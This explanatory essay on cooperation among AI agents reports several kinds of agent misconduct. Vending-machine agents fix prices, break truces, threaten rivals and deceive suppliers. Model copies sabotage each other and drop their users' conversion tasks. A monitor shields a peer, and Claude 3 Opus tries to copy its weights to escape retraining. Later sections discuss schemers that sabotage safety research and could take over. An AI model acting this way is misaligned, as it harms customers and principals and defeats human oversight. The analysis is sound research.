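Tran and Yu also trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to earn more in the pricing game. When it trained against a tit for tat seller, it learned to keep prices high but never to punish. When it trained against a seller that undercut it, it learned to match the cuts, and in four of nine training runs this made a 10% cut unprofitable. A developer who only wants a pricing agent to cope with aggressive competitors could therefore produce one that enforces a cartel.

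### Agents that can talk to each other

Agents that can send messages often agree on prices explicitly. In a pricing game in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents each tried to maximise their own profit. When they had a private channel, one warned in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. Without the channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

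In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. In a competitive version called the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email each other. The instructions, which the website Claude World reproduces, told the agents to do whatever it took to maximise their balance.

In a Ukrainian report on one run, Sizov (2026) describes GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 competing to sell drinks from vending machines. All three bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. This cost Sol one cent a bottle, but it would sell three times as many bottles if every customer chose the cheapest machine. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the new price, Sol asked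 the simulated management to fine it, but the management never intervened in anything.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 price truces over the whole test, while the GPT model broke two and Kimi one. Opus 5 also recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but later moved back towards doing it. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, was better at keeping a cartel together. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, it considered whether a proposed arrangement was collusion, decided that the simulation allowed it, and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It also threatened competitors with a price war if they undercut the agreed price.

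These agents had an unusually ruthless instruction, and Opus 4.8's reasoning shows that it knew it was in a simulation, so they may behave better in a real business. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that none of these three newer models colluded, even though they also had to make as much money as they could. They avoided that way of harming customers, but all three deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments.

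### Divided loyalty

A successful cartel at least makes money for the companies whose agents run it, unless they are caught. Agents can also make agreements that harm their own principals.

Suppose a hospital scores its purchasing agent on how many invoices it clears, and a manufacturer scores its sales agent on how many orders it closes. Each agent is supposed to check the other's records, but every query delays them both. If they stop querying each other, both get higher scores, but the hospital pays for gloves that never arrived and the manufacturer overlooks missing payments. The norm benefits both agents by the measures they pursue and harms their principals, who are outsiders to the agreement even though their own agents made it.

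In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents settled a conflict by abandoning their users' instructions. Three copies of a model each had to convert the same Python program into a different language, and none knew about the others at first. The agents often sabotaged each other, for example by locking accounts or running scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' work. In several runs, however, copies of Claude Mythos 5 agreed to hold a contest and keep the version that performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the others accepted the result and abandoned the conversions their users had asked for.

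The contest was much better than sabotage, and the three instructions could not all be carried out. But the losing agents' users had not agreed to the contest. A user might have preferred the agent to stop and ask, as agents did in many of the other runs that ended in a truce. Principals can require this by not letting agents trade away an instruction without approval, but they then lose some of the speed that made an agent attractive.

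Loyalty between agents is especially dangerous when one is supposed to supervise another. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, warned in Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) that oversight breaks down if a monitoring model protects its peer by not reporting failures. Critics of her team's experiments replied that the set-up may have produced the protective behaviour, and that the models may have known they were in a simulation.

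### Bringing outsiders into the bargain

One reply is that the hospitals should have a say in the agreement. Contractualists can explain why, since the hospitals could reasonably reject a principle that lets their suppliers fix prices. Manufacturers who care only about profit would need a different reason to give the hospitals a say.

Joining the negotiations helps the hospitals little unless they can also stop the cartel. If the cartel will go ahead whenever talks fail, the hospitals must pay the manufacturers at least £200 a day to charge £8, and the lower price would save the hospitals only that amount.

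The bargain looks slightly better if hospitals buy fewer gloves at the higher price. Suppose they buy only 90 boxes at £10. Compared with charging £8, the manufacturers gain £2 on each of these boxes but lose their £4 profit on each of the other ten, so the cartel earns them an extra £140 a day. It costs the hospitals £180 in higher prices, plus whatever they lose by going without ten boxes. If the hospitals paid the manufacturers £160 a day to charge £8, both sides would be better off than under the cartel. But the hospitals would still be £160 a day worse off than under competition, and would be paying only because the manufacturers could collude.

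So the hospitals need a veto, or some other way to ensure that the manufacturers compete if no agreement is reached. They also need to know about the negotiation and have someone represent them, and each hospital would prefer the others to pay for this. Purchasing agents could make joint negotiation much cheaper, but if the hospitals' agents can agree on the price they will accept, they can also form a buyers' cartel and push the manufacturers' price down. Outsiders with nothing to offer in exchange are in an even weaker position, which a later section discusses.

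### Forbidding harmful agreements

By fining manufacturers that join the cartel, the law can give the hospitals something like a veto without requiring them to attend every negotiation. Each manufacturer gains £100 a day from the cartel, so if the authorities catch one cartel in five, the fine must exceed £500 for each day the cartel lasted to deter a manufacturer from joining.

The authorities also need a workable definition of the offence. Calvano and colleagues point out that antitrust policy usually targets explicit agreements. The price floors that Anthropic's agents negotiated would leave a written record, but they could also match prices without exchanging messages. If private channels were banned, the agents might therefore keep prices just as high and leave no written evidence.

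Regulating instructions would be hard too, because Fish and colleagues found that small and apparently innocent differences in wording affected prices. Testing behaviour is more promising. Tran and Yu's method can distinguish punishment from a habit of charging too much, but an investigator would need working copies of the sellers' agents and enough data to recreate their market. Companies could be required to provide these and to answer for what their agents do. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official whom Fish and colleagues quote, said that blaming the model does not count as compliance.

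A ban on agreements between competitors can also prohibit agreements meant to protect outsiders. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that four paying subscribers sued in September 2026. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. The subscribers don't object to any company slowing down on its own. But slowing down alone is difficult in a social dilemma, and a July statement by senior employees of several AI companies referred to "intense competitive pressure" against it.

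If there was such an agreement, it may have harmed subscribers while making other people safer. To judge it, a court would have to weigh the harm to some outsiders against the benefit to others, which is much harder than finding out whether competitors coordinated. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing law can already recognise genuine safety cooperation or whether such cooperation needs special protection.

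### Agents that refuse to harm outsiders

Developers could instead build agents that cooperate only when doing so would not harm outsiders. Simple instructions may help. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) tested a prompt that told pricing agents to avoid collusion without explaining how, and found that language-model agents, unlike the older learning programs, were sensitive to such wording. Mixing different models is a less dependable safeguard, because in the same experiments a larger and a smaller model became price leader and follower, which reinforced the high prices.

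But sellers have little reason to choose an agent that refuses to collude. Against a cartel member, an agent that always charges £8 earns £400 on the first day and £200 a day once the other retaliates. Two agents that maintain the cartel each earn £300 a day. If companies move to whichever agents earn more, as in the calculation by Tewolde and colleagues, the colluding agents can take over. The same selection that made cooperation more common in that experiment would then raise the price of gloves. Developers would need legal liability, or customers who can check which agent a seller uses, to make the harmless agent worth buying.

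The agent must also tell which harms count. A rule against making any outsider worse off would forbid ordinary trade, because when a hospital signs a contract with one manufacturer, the other loses a sale. Measuring harm against what would have happened without the contract doesn't solve the problem, since the losing manufacturer is worse off by that standard too. The rule has to permit harm from fair competition and forbid harm from price fixing, so the agent needs some understanding of why the two differ. Developers could avoid this difficulty by forbidding agents to discuss prices with competitors, a rule that Anthropic's agents without a private channel would have obeyed.

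## What an agent needs in order to cooperate

To tell price fixing from fair competition, an agent must understand how its agreements affect people who never signed them. Contracts make agreements hold only if agents can follow the terms, and reputation does so only if agents care about their future business.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed a research field devoted to these demands. It groups the abilities an agent needs into understanding others, communicating with them, making commitments, and using institutions.

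### Four abilities

Willing partners can fail to cooperate because one misunderstands the other. In one of the paper's games, two researchers, Bill and Rose, each choose between problem C and problem D. Rose prefers C whatever Bill does, while Bill doesn't mind which problem he works on as long as Rose works on it too. If both choose C, each gets 1. But if Bill thinks Rose is equally likely to choose either problem, he expects 0.5 from D and only 0.45 from C, because he would lose 0.1 by working on C alone. So he chooses D and gets 0, while Rose works on C without him and gets 0.5.

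In other games, each party knows what the other wants but not what the other will do. Two hunters can catch a stag together, worth 1 to each, but a hunter who goes after it alone loses 1.2. Hunting hare brings 0 whatever the other does. Hunting the stag is worthwhile only if the other hunter is more than about 55% likely to do the same, so if they don't talk and each thinks the chance is 50%, both will hunt hare. Either could prevent this by saying "stag". A promise to swap caps is hard to believe because the speaker gains by breaking it, but a hunter who says "stag" and is believed does best by hunting the stag.

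A signal must mean the same thing to both agents, but agents from different backgrounds may not share signals. According to Dafoe and colleagues, self-driving cars that dealt well with one another struggled with human drivers, who assert themselves in subtle ways, such as inching forward at a junction.

Talking is less useful when somebody would gain by lying. For example, a driver waiting for a parking space may be blocking the cars behind. The driver would happily let them pass, but any of them could then take the space. Drivers who meant to take it would promise not to, just like those who didn't, so without a way to make promises binding, everyone waits.

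Sometimes the parties need a rule that covers a whole population. Each user of a file-sharing network gains by downloading without uploading, but if everyone does this, there is soon nothing to download. Individual users can refuse to share with freeloaders, but the network can penalise freeloaders on everyone's behalf by slowing service to anyone who doesn't upload. Agents still have to recognise such a rule and use it well, which GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to do with the mediators in *CoopEval*.

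### How the same abilities serve threats and deception

An agent that understands what another agent cares about also knows what to threaten. If it has learned what makes a message seem honest, it can use that knowledge to lie convincingly. An agent that can commit to a promise can also commit to a threat, and skill at designing institutions can help an agent rig them.

More understanding can also undermine cooperation even when no one makes a threat. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, cooperation disappears from every round only if the players can reason far enough about what each knows that the other knows. With ten rounds, they need about ten levels of this reasoning, so players who can manage only three may still cooperate in the early rounds.

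Dafoe and colleagues nevertheless suggest that large, widely shared gains in these abilities tend to do good overall. They expect improvements in cooperation to add up and improvements in coercion to cancel out, as when two chess players both train and neither gains much on the other. They also point out that larger cooperative structures, from multicellular organisms to states, seem to have done better than smaller parasitic ones.

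The chess comparison holds only if both players train. If the manufacturer's agent gets better at making threats and the hospital's doesn't, the hospital has no gain to offset the manufacturer's. Even equal gains in ability can leave both parties worse off, for example if two agents each bind themselves to demand 9 and reach no deal. The hypothesis is plausible for abilities like detecting lies, which protect the agent that has them, but much less plausible for the ability to make commitments.

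The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in this field, invites arguments in *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities* about whether AI systems should have abilities relevant to cooperation at all. It has also funded a project by Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University to measure the abilities that AI systems could use for coercion.

Developers could prioritize abilities that help honest agents more than dishonest ones. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) mentions trusted mediators, reputation systems and hardware that can verify what an agent has observed. Dafoe and colleagues add that commitments requiring everyone's consent, such as contracts, may be safer than commitments an agent can make alone. A manufacturer's agent limited to joint commitments could not bind itself to reject every deal worth less than 9. But Hume's robber also obtained his victim's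 consent, so this safeguard fails against anyone who can make a believable threat before the contract is signed.

### Ability and inclination

An agent that can cooperate may still not do so. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* therefore distinguishes capabilities (what a system can do) from propensities (what it tends to do).

The two kinds of failure need different remedies. The GPT-4o-mini agents that emptied the lake seem to have lacked an ability, since a one-sentence explanation was enough to save the fish. The agents in the catering experiment mostly broke their contracts deliberately, so explaining the terms again would not have helped.

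In *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, the Foundation proposes measuring such properties separately and studying how each affects the outcome when agents interact. The same propensity can help in one setting and harm in another. For example, a readiness to punish deters cheats, but it left the Gemini agents poorer in the donation game.

### What an agent must want

Dafoe and colleagues take agents' preferences as given, but an agent's preferences determine whether it has any reason to use its abilities to cooperate. To gain from an agreement, it must have goals that others can advance or set back. Imagine an agent that wants only to compute digits of pi, on a machine that nobody else can reach. Others have nothing to offer it and no way to hinder it, so it has no reason to accept any limit on its conduct. If it had to buy electricity, it would have a reason to deal honestly with the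 seller.

An agent's goals can depend on how others do and still give it no reason to agree to cooperate. Suppose Bill's agent cares only about how far ahead of Rose it finishes. In the cap game, mutual cooperation gives both players 2, so it is worth 0 to this agent, the same as mutual defection. Defecting while Rose cooperates is worth 3, and cooperating while Rose defects is worth −3. An enforced contract could make this agent cooperate, but the agent would gain nothing by signing it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests that developers may be able to reduce vengefulness and a bias towards caring about relative payoffs by changing their training data or methods.

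Such complete conflict is rare in theory. There are 144 different games in which two players each choose between two actions and rank the four outcomes without ties. Dafoe and colleagues point out that in the great majority of them, the players have some interest in common.

An unlimited appetite doesn't rule out agreement either. Suppose two agents each want as much as possible of a stock of 10 units. If they fight over it, they destroy 4 units and the winner takes the other 6. At even odds, each expects 3 units from a fight, so both do better by taking 5 each. An agent with a 90% chance of winning expects 5.4 units from a fight, so it would refuse 5 but accept 6. Its opponent would do better by accepting the remaining 4, since it expects only 0.6 from fighting.

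Limited wants make agreements much more secure. An agent that needs 5 units and has no use for more will accept the equal split unless it is certain to win, because the split gives it everything it wants. An insatiable agent always wants what the other agent has, so it keeps the agreement only while it would lose more than it gained by breaking it.

Concern for later outcomes matters because many penalties come late. Neither retaliation in future meetings nor a bad reputation can restrain an agent that cares only about its present task, even if it has a long memory and a stable identity. Such an agent can still have a reason to comply if the penalty arrives before the task ends, as it can with an enforced contract, a mediator, or a partner that reads the agent's program before moving. The hospital's agent would take account of a deposit it could lose during the purchase, but would ignore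 a lawsuit next year unless its developers had made the hospital's later losses part of its goal.

### Complying when it no longer pays

All these reasons disappear when a breach becomes profitable overall. Rawls called an arrangement that rests on such reasons a modus vivendi. Each party keeps to the terms while they suit it and is ready to defect when circumstances change in its favour. He thought a stable and just society needs citizens with a sense of justice, which is the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation, apply them, and act on them because they are fair, and not only because doing so serves their interests.

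Rawls's standard also differs from the contractarian one because he placed reciprocity between altruism and mutual advantage. On his view, someone with a sense of justice would offer fair terms even to a party too weak to insist on them.

Rawls called the sense of justice the first of two moral powers. The second is the ability to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, or a view of what would make one's own life go well. A person needs the first power to be relied on to keep fair terms, and the second to have ends of their own to advance by cooperating. In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls held that anyone with both powers counts as a full and equal member of society in questions of justice.

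*Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar 2026) argues that a system could have both powers without sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Understanding a principle and applying it to cases are matters of thinking, and Rawls's account doesn't require them to feel like anything. Acting from a principle is harder to explain without an inner life. But Rawls objected to strategic compliance because it is fragile, whatever it feels like to the person complying. An agent that kept to fair terms in all circumstances, even when defecting would serve it better, would therefore meet his concern.

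They treat the second power similarly. Rawls would say that an artist who devotes her life to her work has a conception of the good, even if she doesn't care whether the work makes her happy. An artificial agent could likewise take scientific discovery as its end, revise that end for good reasons, and use money or computing power to pursue it. It could also give weight to people's flourishing in its decisions without having warm feelings towards them.

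Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't think any current system has either power. Language models have learned a great deal of moral theory, but they behave too inconsistently to have a sense of justice. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also think it fanciful that a present-day agent could pursue a conception of the good as a person does over a lifetime. They doubt that the powers will emerge on their own as models improve. Developers would probably have to build them in deliberately, by giving agents lasting memory and stable commitments, so people can still choose whether to create such agents.

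The argument moves too quickly from reliable conduct to acting from a principle. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's mechanisms that could make an agent's commitment robust include a filter that intercepts forbidden actions before the agent can carry them out. An agent that keeps trying to cheat and being blocked is like Hobbes's man who refrains only out of fear, because the norm constrains its behaviour without giving it a reason to comply. Training that changed how the agent weighs its options would come closer to making it act from a principle. One sign that the training had worked would be that the agent, unlike a filter that blocks every breach, could tell when a promise no longer applied, for instance because the other party had obtained it by fraud.

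### Objections from consciousness

One objection is that an agent without conscious motives can't act from a principle and can only behave in ways that happen to match it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that nobody can verify such motives in people either. Kant thought we can't be certain even of our own. Developers can at least test an artificial agent in ways they could never test a person. For example, they can put it in the majority and then in the minority in the same vote, and check whether it applies the same principles.

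If an agent interprets fair terms correctly, keeps them under pressure and can justify its conduct to others, its partners have everything they need from it. Some object that a system without experience cannot really understand justice or want anything, and only imitates someone who does, but they would need to say what real understanding would add to cooperation. Rose's decision to hand over her cap depends on what Bill will do, and her payoff is the same whether or not he feels anything when he does it.

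This is a good answer about who can take part in cooperation, but it is weaker on moral standing. A critic can agree that the manufacturer's agent is a reliable partner and still say that nothing can be good or bad for it, just as a profit isn't good for the spreadsheet that shows it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that several leading theories of welfare allow for goods that nobody feels, and that Rawls based people's claims on their freedom to set their own ends rather than on their feelings. They also imagine people having to say "you may put in but you cannot take out" to an agent that had helped to produce a surplus and kept every rule.

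Adding sentience to the requirements for personhood would exclude such agents, but it would have odd consequences. If an upgrade gave an agent with both moral powers the faint sentience of a shrimp and changed nothing else, the agent would go from having no standing to being a full citizen. Requiring something like human sentience would mean having to measure it, and people who feel pleasure and pain only weakly might fail the test.

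These replies depend heavily on Rawls's view that political principles should not rest on disputed theories of the mind. Someone who rejects that restriction can require sentience and accept the awkward cases. Lazar himself briefly defended such a view in 2023, and he and Howells-Whitaker still regard it as defensible. The dispute matters less to a contractarian, for whom an agent gets a share of the surplus if it can withhold cooperation and has a use for what others offer, whether or not it is conscious.

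### Reasoning about a norm and following it

If an agent can treat a norm as a reason, we might expect its reasoning to show this. *MOREBENCH* (2025) tests moral reasoning in language models with 1,000 dilemmas. In some, a person asks for advice, such as whether to force down a bad meal a friend cooked. In others, an AI agent must decide for itself, such as whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Fifty-three people with training in moral philosophy wrote more than 23,000 criteria for good reasoning about these cases and weighted each by importance. Another language model then checked which criteria a model's reasoning met.

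A separate set of 150 cases tests whether models can reason within a given moral theory, with 30 cases for each of five theories, including Gauthier's contractarianism and Scanlon's contractualism. Models did better with some theories than with others and favored Bentham's utilitarianism and Kant's ethics of duty, possibly because of common training methods. Neither a model's size nor its scores in mathematics, coding and science predicted how well it reasoned about morality. The models tested included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, so newer models may do better.

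A high score on the Gauthier cases would show that a model can work out what a constrained maximizer should consider, but not that the model is one. The benchmark grades the reasoning and deliberately leaves the conclusion open. When experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions on 30 of the general dilemmas, the two sets received almost the same average score, 0.53 and 0.55. The model also has nothing to gain by choosing badly, so its answers don't show whether it would keep an agreement it could gain by breaking.

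A model's written reasoning may not produce its decision. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar cite experiments in which the reasoning did not always cause the model's action. A model can also reach the right judgement and then disregard it, as Claude Opus 5 did over price fixing in the vending-machine test.

A better test would give an agent something to gain by breaking its word. In a single cap game that nobody else will hear about, researchers could let Rose's cap arrive first and then raise the payoff for keeping both caps from 3 to 5, 10 or more, until Bill's agent defects. They could then repeat the test without any promise. An agent that defects at the same payoff in both cases has a habit of cooperating that the promise does not strengthen. If it takes a much higher payoff to make the agent defect after promising, the promise itself probably influences it. But the agent must also believe that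 the caps are real, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently from one that thinks it can keep the gains.

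## Contracts between humans and AI systems

When an AI purchasing agent signs a contract for gloves on a hospital's behalf, the hospital gets the gloves and owes the money. The agent owns nothing, and the hospital can delete it the next day. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that the law should let some AI systems make contracts on their own behalf. They propose this to protect people, because they expect a system that profits from dealing with humans to have less reason to fight them.

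The proposal is for AI systems of "moderate power", with roughly human abilities. Such a system plans ahead, anticipates how people will react to it, and has at least some goals that its developers did not intend. People could switch off a much weaker system, and a much stronger one might have nothing to fear from them. The argument depends only on whether the system responds to incentives, not on whether it is conscious.

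### The conflict game

Under present law, an AI system is the property of the company that built it. If its goals overlap with the company's by 40%, and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the company has good reason to shut it down or retrain it. Either would prevent the system from achieving its own goals, so it has reason to resist. If it does, the police and perhaps the army will take the company's side.

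Some evidence of such resistance comes from an experiment cited in *Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya 2026). Claude 3 Opus learned that further training would change its values and then had a chance to copy its weights to another server. In one set-up it tried to do so 35% to 80% of the time, compared with 0.5% when it had no information about the training.

Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a game between two players, "humans" and "AIs". Each can attack the other or ignore it. A human attack is anything that stops AIs from pursuing their goals, including retraining, and an AI attack is anything that does the same to humans. The AIs' payoff comes first:

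| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

A side that attacks alone gets more than it would in peace because it takes the resources the other side would have used. But fighting destroys some of those resources, so the total falls from 6,000 to 5,000. If both sides attack, they destroy more and the total falls to 2,000. Salib and Goldstein also assume that attacking is easier than defending, which is why a side that only defends gets 0. They treat every attack as all-out, since an opponent that survived could strike back.

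This is a prisoner's dilemma, and only the order of the payoffs matters.

### Why punishment and protection fall short

The law usually deters violence by threatening punishment. In this game, however, AIs already expect humans to shut them down or retrain them if they can, so the threat of punishment gives them no further reason to behave.

Another option is to protect AIs from the worst treatment, for example by forbidding companies to delete them. Humans could still make AIs work almost entirely for human goals, which Salib and Goldstein call exploitation:

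| | Humans exploit | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs obey | 1,500, 3,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans exploit AIs, the AIs now get 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by attacking. If AIs obey, humans get 3,500 by exploiting them and 3,000 by leaving them alone. The only equilibrium is therefore for humans to exploit and AIs to obey, and both sides do better than in a war.

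This peace is fragile. If a lone attack were somewhat more destructive and brought the attacker 3,999 instead of 5,000, the original conflict would still be a prisoner's dilemma. But to make obedience worthwhile for AIs, humans would have to give up more than 1,000, which would leave them with less than 2,999. Humans would then rather leave AIs alone and get 3,000, but AIs left alone would do better by attacking, so no level of protection would produce peace. Even with the original numbers, humans who grew kinder and stopped exploiting AIs would put themselves in danger.

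AIs may also doubt that the protection will last. Humans lose whatever AIs gain from it, so humans will always have a reason to withdraw it. That reason becomes stronger if AIs are growing more powerful, because humans may want to attack while they still have the advantage. AIs that expect this have a reason to attack first.

### Many small trades

Humans and AIs could sign a contract not to attack each other, but no court could enforce it, because a side that broke the contract and won would control the courts or have destroyed them. Hobbes thought a covenant needed a power that could punish both parties, and here the parties would be fighting over that power.

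Salib and Goldstein propose to rely on contracts small enough for a court to enforce. An AI might develop a vaccine in exchange for computing time to spend on its own goals. Without a contract, the buyer and seller each get 3 if both perform and 1 if neither does, while a party that takes the other's goods or money and gives nothing gets 5 and leaves the victim with 0. This is the conflict game at a thousandth of the scale. Unlike a war, though, a broken sale leaves the courts standing, and the victim can sue:

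| | Seller delivers | Seller doesn't deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| Buyer doesn't pay | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

If one party breaks the contract, it must compensate the other, and both pay legal costs. Each now does better by keeping the contract, whatever the other does.

The right to make contracts is of little use to an AI whose owner can confiscate its earnings, so it would also need the right to hold property. It would need the right to sue anyone who damaged it, too. Otherwise, as Salib and Goldstein point out, an offer to an AI would be much like a threat, since the human could destroy it for refusing. Gauthier's proviso excludes such bargains for a similar reason. Corporations, which are not human either, already have all three rights.

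Salib and Goldstein use the Portuguese Inquisition to show how insecure property can discourage trade. The Inquisition imprisoned rich merchants of Jewish descent and seized their assets. Foreign merchants could not collect debts from a trader in prison, so they became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese merchant.

Once AIs own something, the law can also punish them effectively, by fining them or excluding them from a market in proportion to the offence. Salib and Goldstein would use such penalties to stop AIs from improving themselves without human oversight and to make them disclose information to regulators. They would not give AIs a right to copy themselves freely or broad rights to privacy, because hidden abilities make each side more likely to misjudge the other's strength, which helps to cause wars.

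### How much trade keeps the peace?

In each round of Salib and Goldstein's combined game, each side can attack, keep its contract or break it. An exchange brings each side 3 and leaves both able to trade again. A successful attack brings 5,000, but any attack ends all trade. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained by attacking.

In that figure, a gain in the distant future counts as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting later gains would in general just mean that more exchanges were needed, but this holds only if d, the chance that another exchange will follow, is high enough. Each side can expect a total of 3/(1 − d), which reaches 5,000 only when d is at least 0.9994. Below that, no number of planned exchanges is enough. In the cap game, a d of 1/2 was enough.

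Exchanges may come quickly, so it makes more sense to discount by the year. A side that discounts the future by 5% a year would need to earn about 250 a year from trade, the gains from about 83 exchanges, for peace to be worth 5,000. Whether this is a lot depends on how much an attacker could seize compared with its yearly gains from trade, and nobody has measured that.

The article's appendix works through a shorter, three-round game. Each side gets 4 from every exchange that both honour, a lone attacker gets 10, and mutual attackers get 2 each. Three exchanges bring each side 12, so neither wants to attack. But the model assumes that an attacker ends up with 10 in total, however much it has already earned. If it could keep its earlier gains, it would have 8 before the last exchange and could reach 18 by attacking, rather than 12 by trading. Both sides would then attack in the last round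 and therefore, as in any game with a known end, in the first.

Salib and Goldstein's main model assumes that trade has a fixed end. Even without one, past trade doesn't deter an attack if attackers keep their earnings. To be deterred, each side must always expect at least 1,667 more exchanges, even after it has grown rich from earlier ones. This depends on humans continuing to have something that AIs want to buy, which the next section discusses.

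Some evidence supports the argument. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a long record of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But Salib and Goldstein also mention that the First World War may have begun out of fear of a rising power, and its main combatants had traded heavily with one another.

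### Why both sides might still attack

Even when trade is worth more than conquest, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking too and 0 by trading. The game has become a stag hunt, like the two hunters' game in the previous section.

How much trust this takes depends on the value of trade. If each side can earn V from lasting peace, trading is the better choice when the chance that the other side will also trade is above

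1,000/(V − 4,000).

With 1,667 exchanges, each side would have to be 99.9% sure that the other will keep the peace. The required confidence falls to 50% with 2,000 exchanges and to about 17% with 3,334. So the number of exchanges at which trade first becomes better than conquest is far too low to make peace safe, but not many more are needed to make it fairly robust.

Salib and Goldstein reply that the law can supply some of this trust. Granting AIs rights would show that humans understand the value of trade and intend to choose it. They recommend granting these rights early, while AIs are still weak enough for humans to dominate, because humans would then be giving something up, which would make the signal sincere.

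Critics might worry that society could not take AIs' rights back if the policy failed. Salib and Goldstein answer that people would probably unite to override those rights after a serious attack by AIs. This is reassuring for humans, but if one frightening incident could end the rights of every AI, a well-behaved system has less reason to rely on them.

### Two players or many?

The model treats all humans as one player and all AIs as another. Salib and Goldstein defend treating all AIs as one player by arguing that copies of one system with identical goals may well act together, and that the first very capable system may discourage investment in others. This defence is less convincing if several companies develop such systems at about the same time. Even an AI that honours every contract could then face an attack because another company's AI has rebelled.

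The human side is more of a problem, as Salib and Goldstein's article shows. A company that shuts down an unwanted system keeps the benefit, but everyone is exposed to the system's retaliation. So a company may attack even when peace would be better for humanity as a whole. Salib and Goldstein answer that law coordinates people. Judges, police and most companies would respect AIs' rights if those rights were law, whereas a judge today would not enforce an AI's contract even if he saw that this would make everyone safer. That is a good reason not to wait for companies to grant the rights voluntarily, but legal rights offer less protection against a foreign government that doesn't recognise them.

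Individual systems are also in use for only a short time. A model that its developer will replace within a year has little future trade to lose, unless it can buy enough computing time to keep running or cares about its successors' profits.

Salib and Goldstein accept that the conflict could be a stag hunt from the start or a game of Chicken, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. They say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. But a remedy for one game may not work in another. In Chicken, trade would give both sides more to lose from a clash without removing the advantage of being the first to commit to attacking.

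### Paying an AI system to admit that it is misaligned

A company could make a deal with an AI system before the law gives the system any rights. In Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris propose offering deals to schemers, which are AI systems that secretly work against their overseers. The proposal concerns early schemers with less than a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future.

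They imagine such a system in 2028. It sabotages safety research when nobody will notice, but it never finds a good opportunity to seize power. The company then replaces it with a more capable system, which does take over. The first system probably gains nothing from this, because its successor may have quite different goals. It is like someone in a besieged city who considers helping the enemy in the hope of a reward. Humans have an advantage over the later AI because they can make the first system an offer before the later AI exists.

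Under the deal, the company gives money to a foundation whose trustees must use it to further the system's interests, as long as this is harmless. In return, the system shows how it has been deceiving people, reports the security flaws it knows about, and stops its sabotage. Most of the money stays invested until better tools make it possible to tell from stored records whether the system kept its side of the deal.

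How much a company must offer an AI system to accept a deal depends on how much the system trusts the company. Suppose the system thinks it has a 1% chance of getting everything it wants if it refuses, and values resources in proportion to their amount. If it fully trusts the company, an offer of slightly more than 1% of everything is enough. If it thinks there is only a 10% chance that the company will keep its promise, the offer must exceed 10%. A system with modest wants would accept much less. The company can't always make up for distrust by offering more, because an implausibly generous offer is harder to believe.

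The foundation is meant to help with this, since the system would mainly have to trust the trustees, not the company. But the law isn't designed to bind trustees to an AI's interests, so they would have to care about the job. Redwood Research also suggests that companies build a record of keeping small promises. They could reserve a marker that only they can put in a prompt, and never lie to a system when the marker is present.

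A system may still doubt that the offer is real, because its developer controls what it reads and can train it to believe false things. According to *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, developers can already implant plausible false beliefs fairly well by training a model on tens of thousands of invented documents. Redwood Research's best suggestion for making a system remember a deal is to train it on documents about the deal, which is much the same technique.

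The *Taxonomy* suggests that a system doing AI research inside a company would know how hard various kinds of evidence are to fake, and could trust evidence that would be harder to fake than to provide honestly. This works only if some evidence remains hard to fake, so the *Taxonomy* recommends considering a halt to some research on implanting beliefs. But safety researchers often need to deceive models so that the models don't recognise tests.

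A company that pays a system by opening a bank account for it and giving it the password could still take the money back, and the system could not sue. The *Taxonomy* therefore favours payments that the system can verify at once and the company can't reverse. It considers these most promising when exchanged for evidence of misalignment that people can check immediately. For example, a company might provide computing time as soon as the system demonstrated a hidden ability.

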